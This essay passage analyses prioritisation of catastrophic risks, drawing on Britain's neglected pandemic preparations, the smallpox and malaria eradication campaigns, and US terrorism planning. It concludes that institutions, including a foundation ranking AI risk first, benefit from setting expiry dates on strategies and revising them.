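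The amounts were small compared with the damage. Britain's government expects to have spent more than £376 billion because of Covid-19. Two dollars a year for each person in Britain is roughly £100 million. Even if proper preparation had cost 100 times as much, £376 billion would have paid for more than 30 years of it. Preparation wouldn't have prevented all of that spending, but it would have been worthwhile even if it had prevented only a small part.

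Britain shows that a threat can rank first and still lack money and attention. In February 2017 the prime minister, Theresa May, told a committee of ministers that pandemic flu was the greatest risk the country faced. The committee never met again. A new board of officials was supposed to fix the problems that Exercise Cygnus had revealed, but by August Hammond had reported that it lacked enough resources. The board then held no meetings from November 2018 to November 2019, while the government was preparing for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union.

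One reason for this neglect may be that unneeded preparations look like waste. The 2009 swine flu pandemic was mild, and Britain never needed much of the vaccine and protective equipment it had stockpiled. Hallett thinks the experience gave governments a false sense of security. If she is right, later warnings were harder to take seriously because the swine flu threat had seemed exaggerated.

This case counts against the idea that neglected risks would get enough money if people stopped concentrating on one. Governments mostly spent the money on things voters would notice sooner, and nobody had to choose between preparing for a pandemic and preventing some greater catastrophe. A public ranking might have helped if it had come with a budget, a deadline and a minister who had to explain any delay.

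### What separates the cases

These cases can't show how often planning around one threat goes wrong, because they aren't a random sample. Governments hold inquiries after disasters, but usually not when an agency prepares for one threat and that threat arrives as expected. If preparation prevents an attack, the public may never hear of it. The American focus on terrorism may have saved lives, but nobody can count them to compare with the deaths in New Orleans.

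Choosing only successes creates the opposite bias. Anyone who studied only the smallpox campaign would overestimate what concentrating on one threat can achieve. The WHO's earlier campaign to eradicate malaria, which began in 1955, had an equally clear goal, but the WHO gave up on worldwide eradication in 1969, partly because mosquitoes had become resistant to insecticides. A fairer study would choose institutions by how they planned, before anyone knew the results. In 2019, such a study might have listed Britain as a model, since an international index ranked it among the world's best-prepared countries.

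The cases tentatively suggest that a narrow plan is most likely to work against a known, predictable threat. Health workers could build a campaign around smallpox because the virus behaved in much the same way everywhere. The next pandemic or terrorist attack may differ from the last in ways that matter, so a plan built around one version can fail even if the planners chose the right danger. Knowing the threat isn't enough, though, because malaria was also a well-known disease and the campaign to eradicate it worldwide failed.

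It also matters whether people can use capacity built for one threat against another. South Korea's laboratories and America's emergency radios had many possible uses. That flexibility is the practical case for broad interventions and layers of defence, but equipment helps only if the rules let people use it and there are enough staff. New Orleans had trouble with the rules, and some African vaccination programmes had trouble with staffing.

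The cases differ most clearly in how quickly people changed their plans. The smallpox campaign switched methods when a better one appeared. Britain kept the same pandemic strategy for more than eight years, despite outbreaks of MERS and Ebola and discouraging results from its own exercises. The United States opened one of its main terrorism grants to other catastrophes only after a city had flooded. Since smallpox was also the easiest threat to define, these few cases can't show how much of the campaign's success came from changing the plan.

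Institutions can at least control whether they revise their plans, and revising them need not take many resources. Vallance told the British inquiry that important strategies should have an expiry date, after which someone has to review them thoroughly. A foundation that ranks AI first could set separate expiry dates for its ranking and for its assumptions about what an AI catastrophe would look like.
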